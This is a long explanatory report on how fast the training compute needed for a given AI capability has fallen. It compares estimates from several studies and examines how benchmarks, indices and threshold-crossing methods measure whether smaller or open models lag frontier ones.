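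The evidence is thin and includes no measurements of how the gain changes with compute. Forethought gives two reasons why this would be hard to measure. Reinforcement learning follows several other training stages, each of which affects the result. Its main benefit may also be that models get better at unfamiliar kinds of problem, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure that.

### An experiment that would settle it

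To find out how often gains hold, researchers would have to choose the techniques before knowing how they perform in large models. They might take 20 recent ones, including some that did badly in small tests, so as not to miss any that help only at scale. They would train models with and without each technique at every tenfold increase in compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Each time, they would need to choose suitable hyperparameters for both versions and increase the amount of text along with the model, to avoid the problems that affected the tests of optimizers and mixtures of experts.

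The researchers would use the results up to 10²¹ FLOP to predict each gain at 10²² and 10²³, and publish the predictions before starting the larger runs. Small models would be a reliable guide over at least that range if most of the predictions were right, but not if the best techniques at 10²³ FLOP were mostly ones that had ranked low in the small runs. The researchers could then train the same models with reinforcement learning on one set of problems, which would show how its benefit changes with model size.

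The cost would be high for a university but not for a large AI company. If a GPU does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3.44 an hour, a run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $240,000. Testing twenty techniques against one baseline would take 21 runs and cost about $5 million. Repeating the comparison at 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $500 million. The leading companies probably already have many of these measurements from the tests they do before large training runs, but they rarely publish them.

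## How fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen

Companies rarely publish experiments like these, so outsiders mostly estimate the pace of efficiency gains from the release dates, test scores and estimated training compute of models on the market. Their estimates differ enormously, partly because the data are poor and partly because the studies measure different things.

### Fitting a line or a formula

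One method starts with a fixed capability level, such as a score of 40 on some test. You list the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fit a straight line to their compute, in orders of magnitude (powers of ten), against their release dates. A slope of 1 means that the compute needed falls tenfold a year. A slope of 1.21 means that it falls by a factor of 10^1.21, or about 16, which is four halvings a year, or one every three months.

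The other method fits a single formula to all the models, with capability depending on both compute and date. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute raises a model's score by 10 points, and models released a year later score 5 points higher with the same compute. Gaining those 5 points from compute alone would take about 3.2 times as much (the square root of ten). Better methods therefore cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of about 3.2 in that year.

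Fitting a line doesn't require a theory of how compute affects capability, but there are usually only a few models to fit it to. A formula can use far more data, but the estimated rate will be wrong if compute and capability aren't related in the way the formula assumes.

### From 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual starting point, an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. It adapted a formula that *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) had fitted to over a hundred image-recognition models. In image recognition, better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year.

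Ho and colleagues used about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and their losses on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of text, the Penn Treebank. They took the standard scaling law and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D with "effective" amounts that grow over time:

N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of release, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the rates at which methods improve. A billion-parameter model therefore counts as larger the later it is released. The best-fitting rates imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Epoch AI's newsletter, using updated data, gives a much wider interval for the yearly factor, 1.5 to 64.

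The 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain comes from applying this trend to the years 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They warned that their result does not show that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a huge one, because some methods help only at large scale.

### One scale for many tests

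Most tests become too easy for new models within a year or two, which makes it hard to follow progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets round this by combining 38 tests into one capability scale for 179 models. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The researchers then used the formula

C = k · log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and the logarithm is natural. The constant k shows how much capability a developer gets from more compute, and b shows how good the methods are.

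Estimating k requires families of models built with the same recipe at different sizes. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had enough data, with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

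The estimate depends heavily on which of those twelve models are used. With only Llama 2, k is 0.20 and the rate is about fourfold a year, while with only Llama 3.1, k is 0.12 and the rate is about twentyfold. When k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must account for more of the improvement. The researchers could not explain the low value for Llama 3.1. Their full range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year.

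The central estimate excludes distilled models. Including them lowered it only from six to five. The formula also assumes that k is constant, meaning that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale. The researchers said they didn't have enough data to test this, so their result can't help settle whether gains depend on scale.

They also drew lines at fixed capability levels. According to Epoch AI's summary, this gave a central estimate that the compute needed fell tenfold a year, with results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold.

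### MIRI's twelve lines

The capability scale paper treats drawing lines as a less reliable method and leaves it to an appendix. In December 2025, MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, made it the main method of an analysis. Its author argued that twelve Llama models were a weaker basis for an estimate than the larger set of models used to draw the lines.

MIRI combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which was then an average of ten tests. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and has a line for every fifth point on the index.

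| Index score | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26-fold |
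| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6-fold |

The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16-fold. The author also averaged the slopes, giving more weight to the levels that seemed more reliable and none to the top three. The weighted average was 1.76 orders of magnitude, or 57-fold, which the author rounded to 60 in the title. After considering other studies, the author's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate was between 2-fold and 200-fold.

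The most extreme figures come from turning short periods into yearly rates. At a score of 45, the line falls about 330-fold in under seven months, which works out to 30,000-fold a year. At a score of 50, the line joins two models that came out five weeks apart and differed in compute by about 7 per cent. The median is the safer of MIRI's two results, because leaving out the score of 45 lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25 but leaves the median at 16.

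Even the median may be too high. GPT-4 starts the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because there was no usable data for the weaker models before it. It scores 21.5, so a model trained with less compute could probably have reached a score of 5 at the time. Data errors can also inflate the estimate, because a line through the lowest compute figures picks out any model whose compute is underestimated. Early versions of the analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year because of wrong entries for a couple of models.

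MIRI checked the result against two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 11 times less, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 47-fold a year. But a later stage of training taught the newer model to reason at length before it answers, and running it on the whole index cost about $38, 11 times more than the $3.40 for the older model. Longer answers can't explain the whole reduction in training compute, though, because the versions of the two models without this later training were also very close in ability.

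### The dispute over Grok 3 and Llama 3.1

A reader objected that MIRI's high rate was mainly due to two models, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which many people believe made up for inefficient methods with a huge amount of compute. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a level of capability, the next model to reach it will look like a breakthrough even if it uses ordinary methods. The reader wanted separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

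When the author reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The lines for scores of 30, 35 and 40, which didn't include either model, already showed falls of 16-fold to 26-fold. The reader withdrew the claim but noted that Grok 3 alone probably caused most of the drop from 57 to 44. The author and the reader agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress, and they made similar forecasts for the next year.

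The objection still has some force at individual capability levels. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, according to the estimates. Training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. OpenAI's o1 would have reached the level before either of them, probably with less compute than Grok 3, but MIRI had no good estimate of its compute. Including o1 would have made the trend line for that level less steep. However, the reader expected missing closed models to make most estimates too low, so the overall direction of the error is unclear.

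They also discussed whether newer models are better prepared for the tests rather than more capable, either through tuning or because test questions leaked into the training text. Either would make the compute needed for real ability seem to fall faster than it does.

### The price of running a model

*The Price of Progress* measures how much it costs to use a model, rather than how much compute is needed to train it. For each model, the researchers multiplied the number of tokens it used on a test by the lowest available price per token. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted a formula for price based on score and date.

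The price of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Part of that fall came from companies cutting profit margins and from cheaper chips. Removing both effects leaves the threefold yearly fall that Byrnes attributes mainly to distillation.

This matches the rate that Ho and colleagues found for training but doesn't confirm it, because a smaller model trained for longer can cost less to run even if it took no less compute to train.

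The rates also differ greatly by performance level. The price of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. These figures include the effects of competition and hardware. The researchers suggest that developers of the better models may use distillation and mixtures of experts more.

### Fifty-fold or 8,000-fold

Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores from MMLU-Pro. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use to answer.

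In their formula, ten times the compute adds 0.789 to a model's transformed score. A release after June 2024 rather than before October 2023 adds 0.692, whoever the developer is. Dividing 0.692 by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, so methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed about 7.5-fold. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, that is about 3.5-fold a year. But the figure for models released between October 2023 and June 2024 is 0.702, so the estimates show no shared progress after mid-2024. The uncertainty is large enough that there may have been some, but these estimates are a poor basis for assuming a steady yearly rate.

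At the frontier, they compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best early model in their data, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold, and the transformed score rose by 2.5. The formula attributes 2.9 to compute, which is more than the whole improvement. It adds 0.7 for shared methods and 0.3 for the developers' own techniques, and subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient than usual for an OpenAI model. (The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

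Two details probably exaggerate the role of compute. Llama 2 wasn't really at the frontier, since GPT-4 was already available. And OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute, so the researchers used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the figure Mohri and colleagues give for the largest pre-training runs. With the lower figure, compute would contribute about 2.2 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the improvement. When the researchers repeated their analysis without these outside estimates, compute still mattered most.

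The compute needed for a given capability fell rapidly far below the frontier. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6 per cent, after correction for guessing, with about 10^23.1 FLOP. NVIDIA's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0 per cent with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction in compute. Shared methods and the developers' own techniques, including the use of teacher models, contributed about equally to this reduction.

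That comparison covers ten major developers. With smaller developers included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold, although the researchers don't show the results behind this figure. At least one model had reached that capability level by January 2023, and the data end 26 months later. Over that period, a 50-fold reduction works out to about 6-fold a year, and an 8,000-fold reduction to over 60-fold a year.

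According to the formula, small developers were on average less efficient than any of the major ones, so a few unusual models must be responsible for the larger figure. Even within the major companies, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times less compute than one at the 10th, after allowing for release date and developer. With that much variation, the lowest compute in a sample tends to fall as the sample grows, even if nobody's methods improve. This also affects MIRI's lines, because many more models came out in 2025 than in 2023.

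### Whether better laboratories use more compute

A further complication for all these studies is that developers choose how much compute to use. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that everyone's methods are equally good at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed that this assumption could make the estimated rate too low or too high.

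If the companies with the best methods also train on the most data, their models have low losses partly because of the methods, but the formula attributes the whole effect to data. It therefore underestimates how fast methods are improving. The opposite error could also occur. A company with excellent methods may beat its rivals with a modest amount of data and see no reason to pay for more. Data would then seem less useful than it is, and the formula would overestimate how much methods have improved.

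Whitfill simulated both cases using the original study's dataset sizes and dates, and set the true rate of progress at 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when better methods tended to be used with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93 per cent when they tended to be used with less (a correlation of −0.5). The exact figures depend on how much methods vary between companies, which Whitfill had to assume.

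Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. In experiments that keep the methods fixed, the exponent linking loss to data is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed would halve every six years instead of every eight months, falling by a factor of only 1.12 a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data.

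In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho called the criticism potentially devastating but still thought that the compute needed falls several-fold a year. One reason was that different ways of estimating the rate all give fast ones, but the studies share many of the same problems, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Ho also compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released about five years later. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, which Ho says implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. At 1.12-fold a year, the total gain over that time would have been less than twofold.

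Whitfill prefers experiments because they let researchers assign the methods and the compute. Experiments so far give lower rates, such as 1.6-fold a year in the speedrun, but they use small models and may miss gains that appear only at scale.

### Catch-up rates and frontier rates

The table puts the main estimates side by side. The yearly rates for Mertens and colleagues are conversions of their totals.

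| Study | Data up to | What fell | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2023 | Training compute for a given loss | about 3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2025 | Training compute for a given capability, from the most capable models | about 6 |
| MIRI, median | 2025 | Least training compute at a fixed level | 16 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2025 | Least training compute at a fixed level | 57 |
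| *The Price of Progress* | 2025 | Cost of running open models, without hardware savings | about 3 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared methods | March 2025 | Training compute for a given score | about 3.5 |
| Mertens and colleagues, major developers | March 2025 | Least training compute for a low score | about 6 |
| Mertens and colleagues, all developers | March 2025 | Least training compute for a low score | over 60 |

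None of these studies fully captures improvements in the later stages of training, because companies publish little about the compute they use for those stages. Epoch AI's newsletter cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a one-time gain of roughly tenfold on tests such as GPQA and MATH. Allowing for later training, Ho's best guess is a gain of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

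Catch-up progress can easily be faster than progress in methods at the frontier. The first company to reach a capability level usually wants to get there quickly and may waste a lot of compute. Suppose it uses five times as much as the best methods at the time require, and those methods then improve threefold in a year. A careful developer could reach the same level a year later with a fifteenth of the compute. A study would report 15-fold catch-up progress for that year, although methods had improved only threefold. The following year, with no waste left to remove, catch-up would slow to threefold.

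The formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lets us check whether MIRI's higher figure, a 57-fold yearly improvement in methods, could also describe the frontier. The best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year from better methods and extra compute together. With k at 0.168, a 57-fold improvement in methods would add 0.68 units a year by itself, more than that total. A sixfold improvement would add 0.30, leaving 0.25 for compute. Compute would have to grow about 4.4-fold a year to add that much, which is close to the 4.1-fold annual growth that Gundlach and colleagues used for notable models. With the lowest k, 0.12, the 57-fold rate would fit only if compute at the frontier had grown just 1.7-fold a year. MIRI presented its figure only as a rate of catch-up and did not claim that it applied to the frontier.

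The same study estimated progress among models that used the best methods of their time, whatever their capability. Their efficiency improved about ninefold a year, compared with sixfold for the most capable models. This fits the idea that efficiency can improve faster away from the frontier, but the ranges for the two estimates overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

Fast catch-up also doesn't mean that new methods help small models more than large ones. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers into two halves by training compute and fitted their formula to each. By their conversion, shared methods cut the compute needed about 51-fold in the upper half and 1.7-fold in the lower half. The upper figure is high partly because extra compute improved scores much less in that half, so matching the gain from a better method would take much more compute.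 The lower figure is too uncertain to rule out no progress.

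## Comparing capability across model sizes

Whether a small model has caught up with last year's frontier depends on how you measure capability. Researchers have used prediction loss, scores on single tests and indices that combine many tests, and the choice can change the estimated lag by months. Epoch AI, for example, found that models that fit on a gaming GPU lagged the frontier by about six months to about twelve, depending on the measure.

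### Validation loss

Loss is a good way to compare models when one team trains them all on the same text, as in most scaling experiments. It is a poor way to compare models from different companies, partly because each company has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage. The first model's tokenizer splits it into 250 tokens, and the model's average loss per token is 2.0, for a total loss of 500. The second model's tokenizer splits it into 200 tokens, and the average loss is 2.4, for a total of 480. The second model predicts the passage better, even though its loss per token is higher. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for the difference in tokenizers, but outsiders can rarely get all the probabilities they need from a closed model.

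*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that gaps in loss also tend to shrink as compute grows. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a developer with a hundred times a rival's compute might reach a loss of 2.13 against the rival's 2.58, a gap of 0.45. If both then used a hundred times more compute, the gap might be only 0.22.

### Floors and ceilings

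Test scores are easier to interpret, but each test is informative only over a limited range of ability. Models that guess on four-option questions score about 25 per cent, even if some are much worse than others, and this mainly affects small models. A good model and an excellent one can both score close to 100 per cent, which is mainly a problem when testing frontier models.

Tests that are too hard or too easy can distort a comparison. On a very hard test, small models can improve for years while their scores stay near the floor, then seem to make sudden progress. On an easy test, frontier models' scores approach the maximum, so small models close the gap even if the frontier is advancing as fast as ever. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found something similar on an older public leaderboard, where extra training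 compute brought little or no improvement on five of the six tests in the later period. They took this as a strong sign that the tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data.

### How the ECI is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get round floors and ceilings by joining easy tests to hard ones. It uses item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

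1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. Models that have taken several of the same benchmarks link those benchmarks, so two models can have comparable ECI scores even if they have taken none of the same ones. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

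Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. According to the formula, a gap of 10 ECI points would look like this:

| ECI of the two models | ARC-AGI scores | WeirdML scores |
|---|---|---|
| 120 and 130 | 0.5% and 4% | 12% and 23% |
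| 140 and 150 | 25% and 72% | 39% and 59% |
| 165 and 175 | 98% and 99.8% | 83% and 91% |

A small error in a benchmark score matters much more when the score is close to zero. On ARC-AGI, going from 50 to 52 per cent corresponds to a gain of about 0.4 ECI points, while going from 2 to 4 per cent corresponds to 3.4. The best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, so a two-point error on ARC-AGI would change a small model's estimated lag by ten days in the middle of the range and by about three months near the bottom.

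Epoch AI includes a model in its Capabilities Index only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, after an adjustment for the scoring range. This excludes models that fail nearly everything, including most very small ones. Epoch AI also prioritises testing frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is less complete, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The index is therefore better suited to comparing the frontier with models a little behind it than with models of a few hundred million parameters.

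A single number also leaves out much of how models differ. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between how pairs of benchmarks rank models, so a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on another. But its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one general factor explains only about half of the variation in scores. Models score high on the second, much weaker factor if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced maths, and Anthropic's Claude models score highest.

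Small models are often specialised, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that such models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with an ECI of 160 on maths benchmarks alone but 155 overall. At 14 points a year, that 5-point gap equals about four months of frontier progress.

The size of an ECI point also depends on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Measuring the lag in months avoids part of this problem. Stretching the top of the scale would widen the gap in points, but a small model would still match an earlier frontier score on the same date.

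### Hard maths and stored knowledge

Small models seem to catch up much sooner on some abilities than on others. Zhang and colleagues measured this with thousands of open models released between 2022 and 2026. For each test, they estimated the score that only 2 per cent of models of a given size and date would exceed, using the formula

logit(q) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg(t) + θx·g(t)

Here q is that score, logit(q) is ln(q/(1 − q)), and x is the logarithm of the number of parameters. The term φ(t) is a smooth trend over time, and g(t) is 0 in the early period and 1 in the late one. The last term lets the effect of size change between the two periods. For models with 13 billion parameters, the formula gives these scores:

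| Test | Start of the data | End of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The likely reason is that reasoning methods can be reused more than facts can. A small model can learn one method for solving equations and apply it to thousands of problems, but each fact about chemistry or law needs its own space in the parameters and often doesn't help with the next. Zhang and colleagues also found that training after pre-training raises maths scores a great deal but adds little on MMLU-Pro, where models are already close to their best score when pre-training ends. It is therefore easier for a developer to teach a small model to use what it knows than to add knowledge it has no room for.

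But part of the difference arises because maths scores are already close to the maximum. In the late period, the estimated effect of size is larger on maths (0.76) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47). If x is a natural logarithm, a model with 65 billion parameters, five times as many, would score 0.98 on maths, a gain of only 4 points, and 0.70 on MMLU-Pro, a gain of 18. Yet it would make about 70 per cent fewer errors on maths and 37 per cent fewer on MMLU-Pro. On a harder maths test, the advantage of size might be obvious again.

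A model with few parameters may still have taken a lot of compute to train. Training 13 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around half the compute used to train Kimi K2. When Zhang and colleagues sorted newer models by training compute instead of size, the best maths scores had risen mainly among high-compute models, with little sign of improvement among those trained with less. The result for 13-billion-parameter models is good evidence that small models can become excellent at school-competition maths, but weaker evidence that they can do so with little training compute.

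The split between reasoning and knowledge doesn't show up in every comparison. In Epoch AI's study of gaming GPUs, the lag was almost the same on MMLU-Pro as on GPQA Diamond. However, the models in that study could be up to three times the size of a 13-billion-parameter model, and both tests mix reasoning with knowledge.

### Tuning, contamination and private tests

A test overstates a model's ability if the model's training text included the questions, a problem called contamination. Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on problems very like those in the test. An open model named "Benchmaxx", built on a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, scored 0.48 on MATH Level 5, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 0.08. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated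 high score may come from leaked questions or training for the test. They therefore estimated the score that 2 per cent of models exceed instead of using the highest score.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for contamination in frontier models. The questions in AIME 2025, a maths competition, became public in February 2025, so only models released later could have been trained on them. The researchers used scores on an older maths test to predict 90 models' scores on AIME 2025. The later models did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15). The comparison can't rule out a modest effect, and it wouldn't detect tuning that improved scores on both tests.

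*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, provides stronger evidence of a problem. Eight of the benchmarks are private, meaning that their questions aren't publicly available, and nine are public. For each benchmark, the researchers set thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025.

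Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months on the public ones. The researchers think developers of open models probably tune for public tests, fail to remove all the test questions from their training data, or both. The researchers also speculate that the lag is longer still on real work, because developers train on the kinds of task that are easy to turn into tests. On both sets of benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

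Other causes could explain some of the difference. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category were private, so the difference may partly reflect open models being worse at those tasks. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private maths benchmark, which could have raised closed models' scores. Only three of the nine public benchmarks had a single independent tester who ran every model the same way.

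These figures compare open models with closed ones, not small models with large ones. Kimi K2 is open and has a trillion parameters, while OpenAI's mini models are closed and presumably much smaller than its best ones. But developers have the same reasons to tune small open models for public tests, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, on which Epoch AI found lags of about seven months. If using public tests made these lags look four months shorter, as it seems to for open models in general, the true lag would be about eleven months, close to the twelve Epoch AI found from users' votes. This is a guess, because nobody has run the same comparison for small models.

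### Task length and success on a fixed task

Even when scores are accurate, the gap between two models can shrink on one measure and widen on a closely related one. Fogelson and colleagues show this with a task in which a model must get every step right. If the model has a chance ε of making an error at each step, the longest task it can complete half the time has about 0.69/ε steps.

Suppose a small model makes an error on 2 per cent of steps and a frontier model on 1 per cent, and any error fails the task. The small model can then complete tasks of about 34 steps half the time, and the frontier model tasks of about 69 steps. On a 10-step task, they succeed 81.7 and 90.4 per cent of the time. Later, the small model's error rate falls to 0.2 per cent and the frontier model's to 0.05 per cent. They now succeed on the 10-step task 98 and 99.5 per cent of the time, so the gap has shrunk from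 about 9 points to 1.5. But the task length they can complete half the time has risen to about 350 steps for the small model and nearly 1,400 for the frontier model, so the gap in length has grown from 35 steps to over 1,000.

Fogelson and colleagues apply the same idea to the time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. They compare the frontier with a "meek" developer, whose spending on training never rises. This developer still benefits from cheaper chips and better methods, which together make its compute 3.8 times as effective each year. At the frontier, spending also triples every year, for a total of about 11.4 times. Both start level with GPT-4, and the frontier horizon doubles every seven months. With those assumptions, the figures come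 out as follows:

| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Meek horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Meek success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 75% | 42% |
| 6 | 123 hours | 4.9 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 9 | about 4,300 hours | 35 hours | 99.9% | 96% |

The gap in success on one-hour tasks rises to 32 points, then falls to about 4, while the gap in task length keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap must close on any measure that has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows. On a measure without a limit, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if performance rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

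The better measure depends on how the model will be used. Someone who wants short pieces of code, and checks each one, will eventually find little difference between a small model and a frontier model. Chess is a familiar example, since engines keep getting stronger but one running on a cheap phone can already beat any human player. For a month of unsupervised work, however, people will always prefer the frontier model.

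The lag in time is the same on both measures and never shrinks in this example. The meek developer is 1.4 years behind after three years and about 4 years behind after nine. Small models haven't fallen behind like that in practice, probably because their developers can distil frontier models and have raised their own spending. Fogelson and colleagues describe their figures as stylised estimates, and the seven-month doubling time is now too long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

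### Buying a higher score with inference compute

All these comparisons also depend on inference compute, the computation a model does while answering. A developer can let a small model reason for longer, or let it try a problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check. Repeated attempts work best where answers are easy to check, as with code that has to pass a set of tests.

Suppose a small model solves 20 per cent of problems on its first attempt and a frontier model solves 60 per cent. If every problem were equally hard for the small model, ten attempts would solve 89 per cent of them at least once. In practice, some problems are much harder than others, so extra attempts help less. Fogelson and colleagues give a formula that often fits the results:

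log(share solved) ≈ a·k^b

Here k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative constants. If a is −1.61, one attempt solves 20 per cent of problems. With an invented value of −0.5 for b, ten attempts then solve 60 per cent and a hundred solve 85 per cent.

With ten attempts, the small model matches the frontier model's single attempt. If each of its attempts costs a tenth as much, the two also cost the same to run. Comparing only scores and parameters would suggest that a small model had caught up, when its developer had spent more on running it instead of training a better one. If the frontier model also made ten attempts, with the same b, it would solve 85 per cent, and the small model would be 25 points behind again.

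The ECI doesn't correct for this, because Epoch AI fits it to benchmark scores alone. A fairer comparison would give each model the same amount to spend on each question, or show how its score rises with spending. Extra inference compute may also help much less on long tasks. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that it has so far brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon, so a small model that uses extra compute to match a frontier score on short problems may still be far behind on tasks that take a week.

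## How to test a claim of lead or lag

A test of lead or lag needs fair scores and a way to work out from those scores and release dates which came first. The methods range from subtracting one date from another to training models for the purpose, and some can't detect a lead at all.

### Dating the first model to reach a level

The simplest method is threshold crossing, used in the comparison of open and closed models on private and public benchmarks. You subtract the date when one group first reached a performance level from the date when the other did, then average the differences over many levels.

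*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures how long open models, which anyone can download, take to match closed ones. Of 324 open models, 23 scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index than every open model before them. For each of the 23, the paper identifies the earliest closed model with at least the same score. The longest gap is 9.8 months, between Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek-V3, which matched it in December 2024. The shortest is 2.2 months, between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

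The method is biased because it counts a level only once the slower group has reached it. In June 2026 the best open model scored 51 on the index and the best closed model scored 60. Open models had not yet reached the levels in between, so the average excluded those levels, although some may turn out to have the longest lags.

Suppose frontier models reach five levels in months 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, and small models reach the lowest three in months 6, 11 and 16. Those three lags are 6, 7 and 8 months, an average of 7. At month 20, small models still haven't reached the fourth level, 8 months after frontier models did, or the fifth, 4 months after. If those lags turn out to be 9 and 10 months, the true average is 8. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they count those patients as having survived at least until then. You can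 treat the fourth level the same way, as a lag of more than 8 months.

An average lag measured only on release days is too low, because a group's lag is shortest on the day it releases a new best model and then grows by a day every day until its next one.

The definition of the groups can decide the result in advance. If "frontier" means the best model of any size, small models can never come first, because a small model that beats every other model becomes the frontier. Something like this happened in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini got the highest ECI score of any model up to then. A test can find that small models lead only if it defines both groups by size or training compute rather than by score.

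### Four months or seven

Epoch AI avoids the problem with release days by comparing the best open model with the frontier on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On average, the best open model was four months and 8 ECI points behind. But the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap should equal about seven months.

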